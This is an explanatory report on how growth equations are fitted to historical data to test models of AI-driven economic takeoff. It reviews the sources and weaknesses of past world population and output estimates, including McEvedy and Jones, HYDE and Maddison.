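# Historical data on world output, population and computing, and how growth curves are fitted to them to test models of AI takeoff

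## What do takeoff models predict about growth?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) raises economic or technological growth from its present rate to a much higher one. Researchers build takeoff models to work out how suddenly that change would come and what might stop it. Most of the change, if it comes, is in the future, so the models rely on data about past growth. Estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years. Records of computing hardware cover about a century, and records of the computation used to train AI models begin in the 1950s. The useful question about each of these quantities is whether it grew faster as it got larger.

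The usual measure of output is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for inflation. Adding up output across countries requires a common currency, and market exchange rates work badly because a dollar buys more haircuts in a poor country than in a rich one. Economists therefore often convert at purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that equalises what money buys. World output in 2019 was $74 trillion in 1990 PPP dollars, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of long-run growth written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Computing is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The training compute of an AI model is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

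A quantity's annual growth rate is its increase over a year as a percentage of its value at the start of the year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. At 1 percent a year, a quantity doubles in about 70 years; at 3 percent, in about 23 years; and at 30 percent, in a little over two and a half years. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays constant. Exponential growth can be very slow, although people often use the word for anything fast. If the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, doubling times shrink and the growth is superexponential.

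### The growth equation

One short equation covers both cases:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the quantity, t is time, and dy/dt is the amount y gains per unit of time. The constant s sets the pace of growth, and the scale exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B.

With B = 0, the growth rate is s at any size, so growth is exponential. With B between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with size, but less than proportionally. At B = 0.5, for example, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. With B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, and growth is hyperbolic. With a negative B, the growth rate falls as the quantity grows. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his post,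 traces the equation to a 1960 article on world population by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the whole exponent as r, so his r equals 1 + B, and he calls every solution with B above zero a hyperbola.

How long does a doubling take? Turning the equation upside down gives the time needed for each small gain, dt = dy/(s·y^(1+B)). Adding up those times from y to 2y gives

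T(y) = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (s·B·y^B)

The next doubling starts from 2y instead of y. That multiplies the denominator by 2^B and changes nothing else, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. For B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, however many of them there are. Ord illustrates this with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The full solution of the equation, for B other than zero, has the same property:

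y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the size at the start. For positive B the bracket reaches zero, and y reaches infinity, at t = 1/(s·B·y₀^B). Since s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the time remaining is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a page from a research project on AI forecasting, gives about 200 years for a world economy growing at 1 percent a year, which is what the formula yields for B = 0.5.

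That date is a finite-time singularity. In this mathematics, the word means only that a curve has a vertical asymptote, though Ord remarks that it has taken on an almost mystical tone in writing about the future. Output cannot be infinite, so the model must fail at some earlier date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which studies an equation of this type for AI software, notes that the researchers who proposed the equation treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

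Two of Ord's results limit what anyone can infer from shrinking doubling times. First, if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, growth is still superexponential, but the curve does not reach infinity at any finite date. Second, the equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but real feedback takes time. If each round of feedback takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so there is no singularity, however much each round adds. A long record of acceleration is therefore much stronger evidence that B has been above zero than that growth is heading for a vertical asymptote.

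### A worked example

The last complete doubling of GWP took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from GWP since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. With that value, each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68, times as long as the one before.

| Doubling after 2019 | Years it takes | Year it ends | GWP at the end (trillions of 1990 PPP dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.0 | 2032 | 148 |
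| Second | 8.9 | 2041 | 296 |
| Third | 6.1 | 2047 | 592 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 2051 | 1,184 |
| Fifth | 2.8 | 2054 | 2,368 |

The infinitely many remaining doublings take a total of 19 × 0.68/(1 − 0.68) years, or about 41 years using the unrounded factor, so the curve reaches infinity around 2060.

This illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. It sets the timescale from a single doubling and assumes that B never changes. Small changes in B move the end date considerably, from 52 years after 2019 if B is 0.45 to 33 years after if it is 0.65. The curve also requires world growth to have reached 4.4 percent a year by 2019, but actual growth was lower. Another Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), described growth of 20 to 30 percent a year as roughly ten times the current pace, which implies a current pace of 2 to 3 percent.

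### The feedback behind acceleration

The standard explanation for why a larger economy should grow faster is a feedback loop. More output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and those ideas let the same land, labour and equipment produce more. In a takeoff model, machines can replace people in this loop, and models driven by compute use the number of FLOP available where the historical version uses population.

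One person's use of an idea, unlike their use of the other inputs, leaves just as much for everyone else. Roodman shows how this affects growth with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles the labour, capital and skills. That is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each stock rises from 2 to 6. Tripling both technology and the other inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36, so the growth rate has risen. If technology stays at 1, output goes from 1 to 2 to 4, which is exponential growth.

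The loop can break at several points. Davidson dates the decisive break to the demographic transition, around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. More output no longer meant more people, and growth in output per person in the leading economies has stayed near 2 percent a year since about 1900. The link from people to ideas can weaken too, because ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Growth can still accelerate if a richer world increases its research spending enough to outweigh the added difficulty. Natural resources can also limit growth. When Roodman added a depletable stock of them to his simulated economy, the boom exhausted the stock and output collapsed.

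Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop if AI systems substituted very effectively for human labour in production and research. Output would then fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. He thinks we should expect growth to become superexponential again by default. History is better evidence that growth would accelerate than of how quickly it would do so, because the historical B reflects how fast people multiply and how many ideas they have, and B could be different for machines.

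*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI software alone. AI systems do the research, the research improves the software, and better software amounts to a larger research workforce. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, which the paper also calls r, though it is not Ord's r. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. These cases match a negative, zero and positive B. Besides diminishing returns, the frictions Chan and colleagues describe are shortages of data and of compute for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. They think the loop could overcome all of these frictions, but they describe the evidence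 as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### Four shapes a series could take

Under smooth acceleration, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and a log-log graph of growth rate against size is a straight line with slope B. Davidson reports that in Roodman's data series, GWP growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. On this view, a takeoff would continue an old pattern, and growth would pass through every intermediate rate as it rose.

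In a second family of models, growth jumps to a new mode. A growth mode is a long period with its own roughly constant growth rate, such as farming or industry, and the economist Robin Hanson described world history as a sequence of them. Growth would look exponential for a long time, then shift quickly to what looks like exponential growth at a much higher rate. Data from inside one mode would give little warning of the next. When data points are far apart in time, a few large jumps can look much like a smooth curve.

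Most long-range economic projections assume that exponential growth will continue, and the steady record of the leading economies supports this assumption. Theorists disagree about how strong that evidence is. Roodman argues that standard models produce constant growth only when modellers build it in, usually by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. Davidson answers that another class of models explains it, because exponential growth in the number of researchers has roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Although this is the best explanation of steady growth, it also gives reason to doubt that such growth will last, since growth in these models slows once population growth does.

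Growth can level off, with the growth rate falling as the quantity gets larger. The textbook form is the logistic curve, dy/dt = k·y − k·y²/K, where K is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. While y is far below K, the second term is negligible and the curve is almost exactly exponential. Ord points out that superexponential growth could also level off, so the early part of a series may not reveal the ceiling. World output has not levelled off, but AI Impacts finds that growth fell well behind the accelerating trend during the twentieth century and slowed in the latter part of the record.

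Data from the last century support steady or slowing growth, while data from the last ten thousand years support one of the two accelerating shapes. Davidson gives more weight to the recent data when predicting the near future, because they are of higher quality, and gives more weight to the long series the further ahead the prediction is.

### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed distinguishing slow from fast takeoff by growth in world output. In his definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in an analysis for AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in one year requires 100 percent growth, while doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth about five times as fast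 as the average between 2000 and 2019.

Under the growth equation, if a doubling takes one year, the one before it took 2^B years, which is four years or less when B is 2 or below. Any smooth curve with B between 0 and 1 therefore counts as a slow takeoff by this definition, even though it ends in a singularity. A fast takeoff would point to a jump, or to feedback far stronger than hyperbolic growth.

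Kokotajlo generalised the test to check whether world output has ever jumped in this sense. He asked whether every doubling in n years had followed an earlier one that took no more than 4n years, and found two apparent exceptions. GWP doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BCE, but had not doubled in as few as 4,000 years before that. It probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the spread of farming. Both exceptions fall in the period for which the output figures are roughest, so they are weak evidence that jumps happen. The industrial revolution does not break the rule, and that result is more reliable.

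The test measures output, and AI could improve gradually without noticeably affecting it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes AI as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. AI would barely affect world output until it was about to become dominant, and output would then shoot up. A commenter on the post calculates when this would happen, assuming that AI output adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to parity. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this more than doubles world output, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human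 output. World output has then risen by about half over the preceding four years, or by some 70 percent if human output grew at 3 percent a year, so the same gradual process counts as fast.

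## Where do estimates of past world population come from?

For most of history, world output grew mainly because population grew, so estimates of past output depend on estimates of past population. Reliable counts cover most of the world only from about 1950. For earlier dates, researchers have worked backwards from the first censuses, reasoned from what they believed about farming and towns, or assumed a growth rate and used it to fill in the figures. Tables of world totals rarely show which method produced each number.

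### Modern counts

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became widespread in the nineteenth, according to *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021), an economic historian's critique of older estimates. Earlier surveys were rare. After the king's officials surveyed England for the Domesday Book of 1086, the country did not have another full count for about 700 years, according to a Long Now Foundation article on Guinnane's work.

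Most researchers use *World Population Prospects* for the years since 1950. United Nations demographers produce it by combining censuses, birth and death records and household surveys, and estimating the population for the years in between. The UN revises the series every few years, including the figures for past years. Results therefore depend on the data vintage, the version of a dataset as it stood on a given date. Gronenborn, Hausmann and colleagues (2026), in *Diagram*, give the official world total for 2025 as 8.27 billion.

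Even modern figures may miss many rural people. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) tested five widely used maps that divide the world into small squares and estimate how many people live in each. Dam builders have to count the people they resettle, so the researchers could check the maps against counts from 307 dam projects in 35 countries. On average, the maps underestimated the number of people by 53 to 84 percent, depending on the map.

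A shortfall this large in the maps does not imply a similar one in the world total, because mapmakers start from national totals and spread them over the squares. A map can put villagers in the wrong place and still add up correctly. Future reservoirs are also unusual places, so the errors there may not be typical. The world total is too low only if the censuses missed these people, and the dam records cannot be used to distinguish that error from bad mapping.

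### Working back from the first census

Where good records survive, researchers can work out earlier populations from later ones. A country's population in 1500 equals its population in 1600, minus the births in between, plus the deaths and net emigration. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the 1841 census of England and Wales and calculated the population in every year back to 1541, using estimates of births and deaths and more speculative estimates of migration. Few countries have the records to repeat this. In much of Africa, even the twentieth-century colonial censuses that would serve as a starting point are unreliable.

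For the rest of the world, the most influential source is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. They give figures for most countries at intervals of 50 or 100 years, in some cases back to 400 BCE, but rarely explain how they reached them. Guinnane infers from their remarks and figures that McEvedy and Jones worked back from the earliest census, assumed steady growth before the late Middle Ages, gave countries the growth rates of others they thought similar, and judged how many people each kind of economy could support.

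Most comparisons also include John Durand and Jean-Noël Biraben. Durand, a demographer, mainly collected and graded other people's estimates in the 1970s. He gave a D to figures that came from an assumed growth rate rather than from evidence about the place and time. Most of the economist Colin Clark's estimates got a D, according to Newberry's survey of the main datasets, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* Except for China, Durand gave none of Clark's figures for dates before 1750 better than a C. In 1980, Biraben gathered the published figures for each country, drew a curve through them using what he knew of the country's economic, political and medical history, and extended the curve into the past. He said he had neither the means nor the time to go through all the existing documents.

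### The HYDE database

Much recent work uses the History Database of the Global Environment, or HYDE, which researchers in the Netherlands built to study how people have changed the land. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues describe version 3.2, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2015, in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (2017). For 1950 onward, they use the 2008 revision of the UN's population estimates. For earlier years, they rely largely on McEvedy and Jones, the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci and the economist Angus Maddison, and add figures for provinces and individual countries where available. They use today's borders throughout, so they divide a figure for the Roman Empire, for example, among the modern territories it covered.

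World population in millions:

| Year | McEvedy and Jones | HYDE 3.2 | Range of published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 | 1 to 20 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 232 | 170 to 330 |
| 1500 | 425 | about 500 | 425 to 540 |
| 1800 | 900 | 943 | 890 to 1,000 |
| 1950 | 2,500 | 2,531 | 2,400 to 2,558 |
| Now | – | 7,257 (2015) | 8,270 (official figure, 2025) |

The McEvedy and Jones column and the ranges for 1500 and 1950 come from a comparison table from the U.S. Census Bureau. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues found the other ranges in the literature. The HYDE figure for 1500 is interpolated from HYDE's totals for 1000 and 1700 (323 and 592 million) by assuming constant percentage growth between them, so it adds no evidence about the population in 1500.

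Klein Goldewijk and colleagues put the uncertainty in their estimates at plus or minus 1 percent in 2000, 5 percent in 1900, 10 percent in 1800, 25 percent in 1700, 50 percent in 850, 75 percent in 1 CE and 95 percent in 10,000 BCE. They interpolate the uncertainty between these dates. The ranges they print do not always match these percentages. The range for 1800 is 802 to 1,086 million people, or about 15 percent either way, and the range for 10,000 BCE is fewer than 10,000 to 8.9 million, or about 100 percent either way.

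The researchers based these ranges partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and they advise readers to treat the ranges with care. They are not confidence intervals computed from a sample. For 1 CE the range is 58 to 406 million, so the top is seven times the bottom. Because the researchers subtract the same percentage as they add, some lower limits are strangely low. The one for 10,000 BCE is less than a hundredth of the smallest published estimate. For numbers this uncertain, a range in multiples, such as half to double, would make more sense. Roodman still had good reason to use HYDE's percentages to give older observations less weight in his fits, because the percentages at least rank the figures by reliability.

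*HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)* (Klein Goldewijk, 2025) describes a later version of HYDE, 3.5, which uses new radiocarbon dates and archaeologists' assessments to revise when and where farming began. Most of the other major updates Klein Goldewijk lists concern land use in recent decades, and none is a new source for ancient population totals.

### Why the totals agree

For 1 CE, published estimates range from 27 percent below HYDE's to 42 percent above it. They seem close for a time when few states counted their people, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the researchers mostly adjusted one another's numbers.

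McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates from decades earlier, especially those J. C. Russell published in 1948. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps after 1500 and used them extensively for earlier centuries. HYDE draws on both, so it includes figures from McEvedy and Jones directly and through Maddison. Livi-Bacci took his early totals from Biraben. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 study did much to revive interest in accelerating growth, used McEvedy and Jones up to 1920. *Population*, the online chart by Our World in Data, draws on HYDE 3.3. Newberry concludes that few of the datasets, if any, are independent, and that many fairly recent estimates contain figures 40 to 100 years old. Newberry could not trace the UN's pre-1950 figures to any source.

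Some economists have cited the Census Bureau's comparison as support for McEvedy and Jones, whose totals are not far from the others. Guinnane notes that McEvedy and Jones said the totals were similar because they had chosen their figures with the earlier estimates in view.

Maddison changed 23 percent of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500 as new research appeared. He doubled the estimate for Peru in 1000 and raised the one for what is now the United States in 1500 by 125 percent. HYDE's total for 1 CE is 36 percent higher than McEvedy and Jones's, so Newberry overstates the likeness for ancient times in describing HYDE as essentially identical to their estimates apart from the UN data and some regional additions.

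Researchers who argued from separate evidence have disagreed far more. In the early twentieth century, estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact ranged from 1.2 to 18 million. Later work narrowed the range to 1.2 to 6.1 million, but the highest estimate is still about five times the lowest. The close agreement on world totals probably comes more from shared sources than from good evidence.

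### Guinnane's critique

Guinnane objects mainly to economists who treat the atlas as data. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that there were almost no data on Germany's population before the late Middle Ages, and that estimates for Poland before the fourteenth century rested only on general ideas about likely densities. They printed figures for both countries anyway. For Burma they cited a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their series begins in 400 BCE.

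They filled gaps in the data with guesses. For example, they found no useful data on Afghanistan before the twentieth century, so they set its population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. Kenya and Uganda have identical populations up to 1800, and in 35 percent of the countries the population exactly doubles between 1 and 1000 CE. Treating these countries as separate observations therefore counts the same guess many times.

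Some of the figures are also out of date, even for countries with good records. McEvedy and Jones estimated that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26 percent a year between 1650 and 1700. Wrigley and Schofield later found that it shrank by 0.07 percent a year in that period, then grew by 0.26 percent a year from 1700 to 1750, compared with only 0.10 percent in the atlas. A curve through the older figures therefore shows growth slowing between 1650 and 1750, when the better record shows a slight decline and then a recovery.

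Another problem is that McEvedy and Jones inferred some populations from their view of the economy. Economists often use population as a stand-in for output in periods with no output data, which is circular if the population was itself guessed from the economy. As Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation, "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption". Maddison preferred the atlas's figures for Africa because McEvedy and Jones had assumed faster economic change there, but none of the three offered independent evidence for it.

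Estimates of the world total involve the same circular reasoning. McEvedy and Jones defended their low figure for 1 CE partly because it fitted the exponentially rising curve that, in their view, everyone agreed best described population growth. This is the most serious difficulty for studying the shape of growth, since a curve fitted to their figure partly recovers the curve they assumed. Biraben complained in 1979 that most authors assumed more or less regular exponential growth for ancient periods. A milder form of the objection applies to HYDE, whose builders accept their early figures partly because the resulting growth rates seem plausible.

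Finally, Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below 1 million to the nearest 100,000, those between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000, and so on up to the nearest 25 million for populations above a billion. Larger populations therefore carry larger errors. Economists usually assume that measurement error is unrelated to the true value. Such error, called classical measurement error, does not in simple cases bias a study that tries to explain population, but this rounding breaks the assumption. Rounding can also badly distort a single country's growth. McEvedy and Jones show Portugal's population rising from 900,000 in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39 percent, but the unrounded increase could have been anything from a little under 20 to around 60 percent.

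Users of the atlas had defended it before Guinnane wrote. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor argued in 2011 that, despite the measurement problems, no other source offered comparable estimates across countries for the last 2,000 years. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, who studied whether the potato raised populations in the Old World, argued that random errors would not bias their results. They expected their controls for lasting differences between countries, and for shocks common to all countries in a given year, to absorb any systematic errors. Guinnane replies that the best available source can still be poor, and that the atlas's errors are neither random nor constant.

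Guinnane also reran the potato study. McEvedy and Jones give figures for only 12 regions of Africa, and economists had divided these among about 50 modern countries, so every country within a region had the same growth rate in the data. When he removed the African countries whose figures were produced this way, the potato's estimated effect was no longer statistically significant. The estimate fell only from 0.0325 to 0.0296, but its margin of error widened, partly because the study lost almost a third of its observations. The wider margin accounts for most of the loss of significance.

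Much of this matters less for world totals. Rounding to the nearest 5 million changes a total of 170 million by at most 1.5 percent, and the world total doesn't depend on how Africa's population is divided up. Independent mistakes about single countries would also partly cancel. Errors from copied growth rates or a shared belief about how population must have grown do not, because they push the estimates for many countries in the same direction.

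### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeology provides evidence that is independent of the atlas. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, bone or seeds. To build a population curve, researchers collect hundreds or thousands of such dates from a region. Each date is a spread of probabilities over many calendar years. They add up these probabilities year by year and treat a higher sum as a sign of more people. The resulting curve shows relative change in population, and researchers need an outside figure to convert it into a headcount.

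Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that populations grew by about 0.04 percent a year during most of the period since the last ice age, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. HYDE's totals for 10,000 BCE and 1 CE also imply average growth of 0.04 percent a year. The radiocarbon study is a more useful check on HYDE than another table descended from McEvedy and Jones would be. But HYDE's figure of 19 million people in 5000 BCE implies that growth sped up, from about 0.03 percent a year before that date to 0.05 percent after it, while the radiocarbon study found a steady rate.

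There are several reasons to doubt such curves. Older remains have had longer to decay, so the number of dates falls as researchers look further back, even if the population did not change. Researchers can correct for this only by estimating how much has disappeared. Archaeologists also date what interests them and what their funders will pay for, and they may order few radiocarbon dates for a period they can date from pottery or coins. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied too, so converting laboratory ages into calendar years can create peaks and gaps that do not reflect changes in population. A band that moves camp every few weeks may leave more hearths per person than a village. Newberry judges the archaeological record good enough to estimate population in some regions at some times, but too patchy to estimate world population over many millennia.

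### Genetic evidence and the oldest figures

Geneticists estimate past populations from the DNA of living people. Any stretch of DNA in two people descends from a common ancestor, and mutations accumulate at a roughly known rate, so the number of differences between the two copies indicates how long ago that ancestor lived. The smaller the population was, the more recent the ancestor is likely to be. Geneticists can therefore estimate how population size changed by measuring how often lines of descent meet in a common ancestor in each period.

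Gignoux, Henn and Mountain found in 2011, using genetic data, that populations grew five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. That is hard to reconcile with the radiocarbon result of Zahid and colleagues, although the foragers in their study lived alongside the first farmers rather than earlier.

The genetic method measures effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would produce the same genetic pattern. This is usually much smaller than the number of people alive, and the ratio varies. When separate groups later mix, the resulting pattern can look like a change in population size. Families that died out leave no trace in living people. Every date also depends on the assumed mutation rate and generation length. Newberry considers the method too imprecise for estimating world totals.

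For dates before 10,000 BCE, growth studies commonly use figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. Deevey multiplied an assumed number of people per square kilometre by the area he thought they occupied. He estimated that there were 125,000 people a million years ago, 1 million people 300,000 years ago and 3.34 million people 25,000 years ago. Kremer adopted these numbers, and Roodman used them in his longest series. McEvedy and Jones had no better evidence for these dates, and based their estimate partly on how densely gorillas live today.

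Some genetic work points to a much smaller early population than Deevey estimated. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, estimated that human ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The total population would have been larger, since it included children and others who did not breed, but Deevey's figure for a slightly earlier date is almost a hundred times the breeding estimate. Cousins and Durvasula dispute the finding in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*. Even if they are right, Deevey's numbers still depend on the population densities he assumed.

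Roodman mildly prefers the fits that leave out Deevey's three early points, partly because the emergence of language may have changed how growth worked. Leaving them out removes the only observations from the first 99 percent of the period the series covers, which starts in 1 million BCE.

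## Where do estimates of past world output come from?

World output is population multiplied by average income, so a long output series needs income figures as well as population estimates. Statistical offices have measured income across most of the world only since about 1950. Economic historians have reconstructed it for a few countries back to the Middle Ages. Researchers have had to assume or interpolate most of the income figures for the world as a whole before 1820.

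### Recent decades

A statistical office can measure gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, in three ways. It can add up incomes such as wages, profits and rents, or spending on final goods, or the value each industry adds to the inputs it buys. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) combine the national figures into world totals.

The purchasing power parity (PPP) rates used in these estimates come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a worldwide survey of prices. Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018) explain the calculation in *Rebasing 'Maddison'*. For any two countries, statisticians compare what the first country's basket of goods would cost at each country's prices, then do the same with the second country's basket. The two price ratios differ because people buy more of what is cheap where they live. Suppose Indian prices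 came to 30 percent of American prices for an Indian basket and 50 percent for an American one. Statisticians usually take the geometric mean, here the square root of 0.3 × 0.5, or about 39 percent.

Economists often use the Penn World Table for comparisons since 1950. The latest edition, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0* (2025), covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023. It uses the International Comparison Program's prices for 2021 and revised prices for 2017, according to the centre's announcement, *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025). New prices can change how rich one country looks relative to another, even for past years, so the choice of edition matters for output data as it does for population data.

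### Maddison's estimates

Nearly all estimates of world output before 1950 go back to Angus Maddison. He estimated output for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and for more recent years. According to Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), population has risen 22-fold since the year 1000 and income per person 13-fold, so output has risen nearly 300-fold.

Maddison compared countries' incomes in 1990, then worked backwards using each country's estimated growth rates. Even the 1990 comparison was partly guesswork. He had proper price comparisons for 43 countries, which produced almost 80 percent of world output, according to a chapter for the OECD by Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden, the economic historians who continue his work. For the other 113, he relied on proxies and on Penn World Table figures, which economists had estimated from the living costs of expatriates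 and diplomats.

For early centuries, Maddison often had to assume the growth rates too. According to the economist Bradford De Long, Maddison's preferred assumptions in the 1990s were that from 1500 to 1820 income per person stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and by 0.2 percent a year in western Europe. Over 320 years, the western European rate nearly doubles income.

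Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024) covers 169 countries and runs to 2022, but far fewer have figures for earlier periods. When Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues prepared the 2018 version, only 77 countries had any income estimates for years before 1950.

Many published charts join these sources end to end. Our World in Data's *Global GDP In The Last Millennia* (2022) uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward, then works back to 1820 with the Maddison Project's world totals and back to 1 CE with older growth estimates. The line looks the same throughout, although the evidence for the earliest centuries is far weaker.

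### Reconstructing national income

For parts of the nineteenth century, historians can assemble something close to modern national accounts from production censuses, tax records and trade statistics. For the period before 1800, they mostly have data on wages, prices, town sizes and some harvests, so they estimate income indirectly.

Historians usually start by estimating how much food people ate. They calculate real wages from account books that record a labourer's daily pay and the price of bread. The French series draws on wages and prices in sources such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. Historians then assume how strongly food purchases respond to income and prices, for example that a 10 percent fall in real wages cuts food consumption by 4 percent. This lets them convert the wage series into a series for food eaten per person. They correct for trade in food to get farm output,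 which they can compare with harvest or tithe records where these survive. To estimate the rest of the economy, they use the share of people living in towns.

Each step can introduce errors. Daily wages don't show how many days a year people worked, and estimates based on town sizes leave out the spinning and weaving that villagers did at home. Still, separate estimates sometimes agree. Two independent teams studying China both found that income per person fell by about a third in the eighteenth century and barely changed in the nineteenth. Their results contradict the older assumption that Asian incomes stayed constant.

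The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) counts 13 countries with new estimates that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. In the OECD chapter, Bolt and van Zanden's list of recent additions includes 16 places with a series that starts before 1800, half of them in Europe. The longest, for Japan, begins in 724. Some series cover only part of a modern country, such as Holland, northern Italy and the Cape Colony.

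Bolt and van Zanden regard 1820 as the first year for which anyone can estimate income levels in all the major regions. They grade their data from 1 for official statistics to 4 for estimates based on a range of proxies. For 1820, they give five of the eight world regions a 4 and the other three a 3. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, in a review excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, describes an earlier version of this scale whose lowest category was "guess estimates". The estimates for Africa are the weakest. Bolt and van Zanden list the same income for sub-Saharan Africa, $800 a year, in 1820, 1850 and 1870, and they call the region's figures before 1950 highly speculative outside South Africa.

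The country series show that growth began before factories. Around the North Sea, income per person tripled between 1347 and 1820. But this region was a small part of the world, and incomes in China, India and the Middle East stagnated or declined in the centuries before industrialisation. World income per person almost doubled between 1820 and 1900, doubled again by 1960, and more than doubled again by 2000.

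### How the choice of prices changes the past

Maddison estimated a country's income in 1820 by dividing its income in the base year by its growth since 1820. An error in the base-year figure therefore carries back to every earlier date. Prices also change over time, so a comparison between countries that is accurate for a recent year can be inaccurate for the nineteenth century.

Bolt and van Zanden tested three ways of setting countries' income levels, using 1990 PPPs, 2011 PPPs, or all the official price comparisons since 1950. With the last method, they linked each country's earlier income series to its estimated 1950 level. They checked the results against independent studies that directly compared countries' incomes before 1940. They also counted how often each method put a country's income below subsistence, since people cannot live below that level for long.

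| | 1990 PPPs | 2011 PPPs | Several benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the independent comparisons explained | 65% | about 57% | about 57% |
| Annual country figures below subsistence | 184 | 312 | 386 |
| Cases below or above a plausible level | Mostly countries in civil war | Iraq the richest country in 1820 | Peru below subsistence for much of the nineteenth century |

The Iraqi result probably comes from oil. Oil prices were low in 1990 and at a peak in 2011, so the 2011 comparison made oil producers look rich, and extrapolating backwards made their past incomes look high too. Using 1990 prices instead of several benchmarks gives an income about three times as high for nineteenth-century Argentina and about a third as high for Cuba.

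These results favour the 1990 base, although none of the methods matches the independent comparisons closely. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024), which accompanies the 2023 database, keeps 1990 as the main benchmark but adjusts growth after 1990 to fit the 2011 prices. It also uses a direct comparison of the United States and Britain in about 1909. A similar correction in the OECD chapter moves the date when American income caught up with British income back to 1880 from the early twentieth century.

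The 2018 database had one series for comparing income levels and another for measuring growth, because a series that gives the best income levels need not give the best growth rates. In 1872, Swiss income was 67 percent of American income in the first series but over 150 percent in the second. Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues could not reconcile the two figures.

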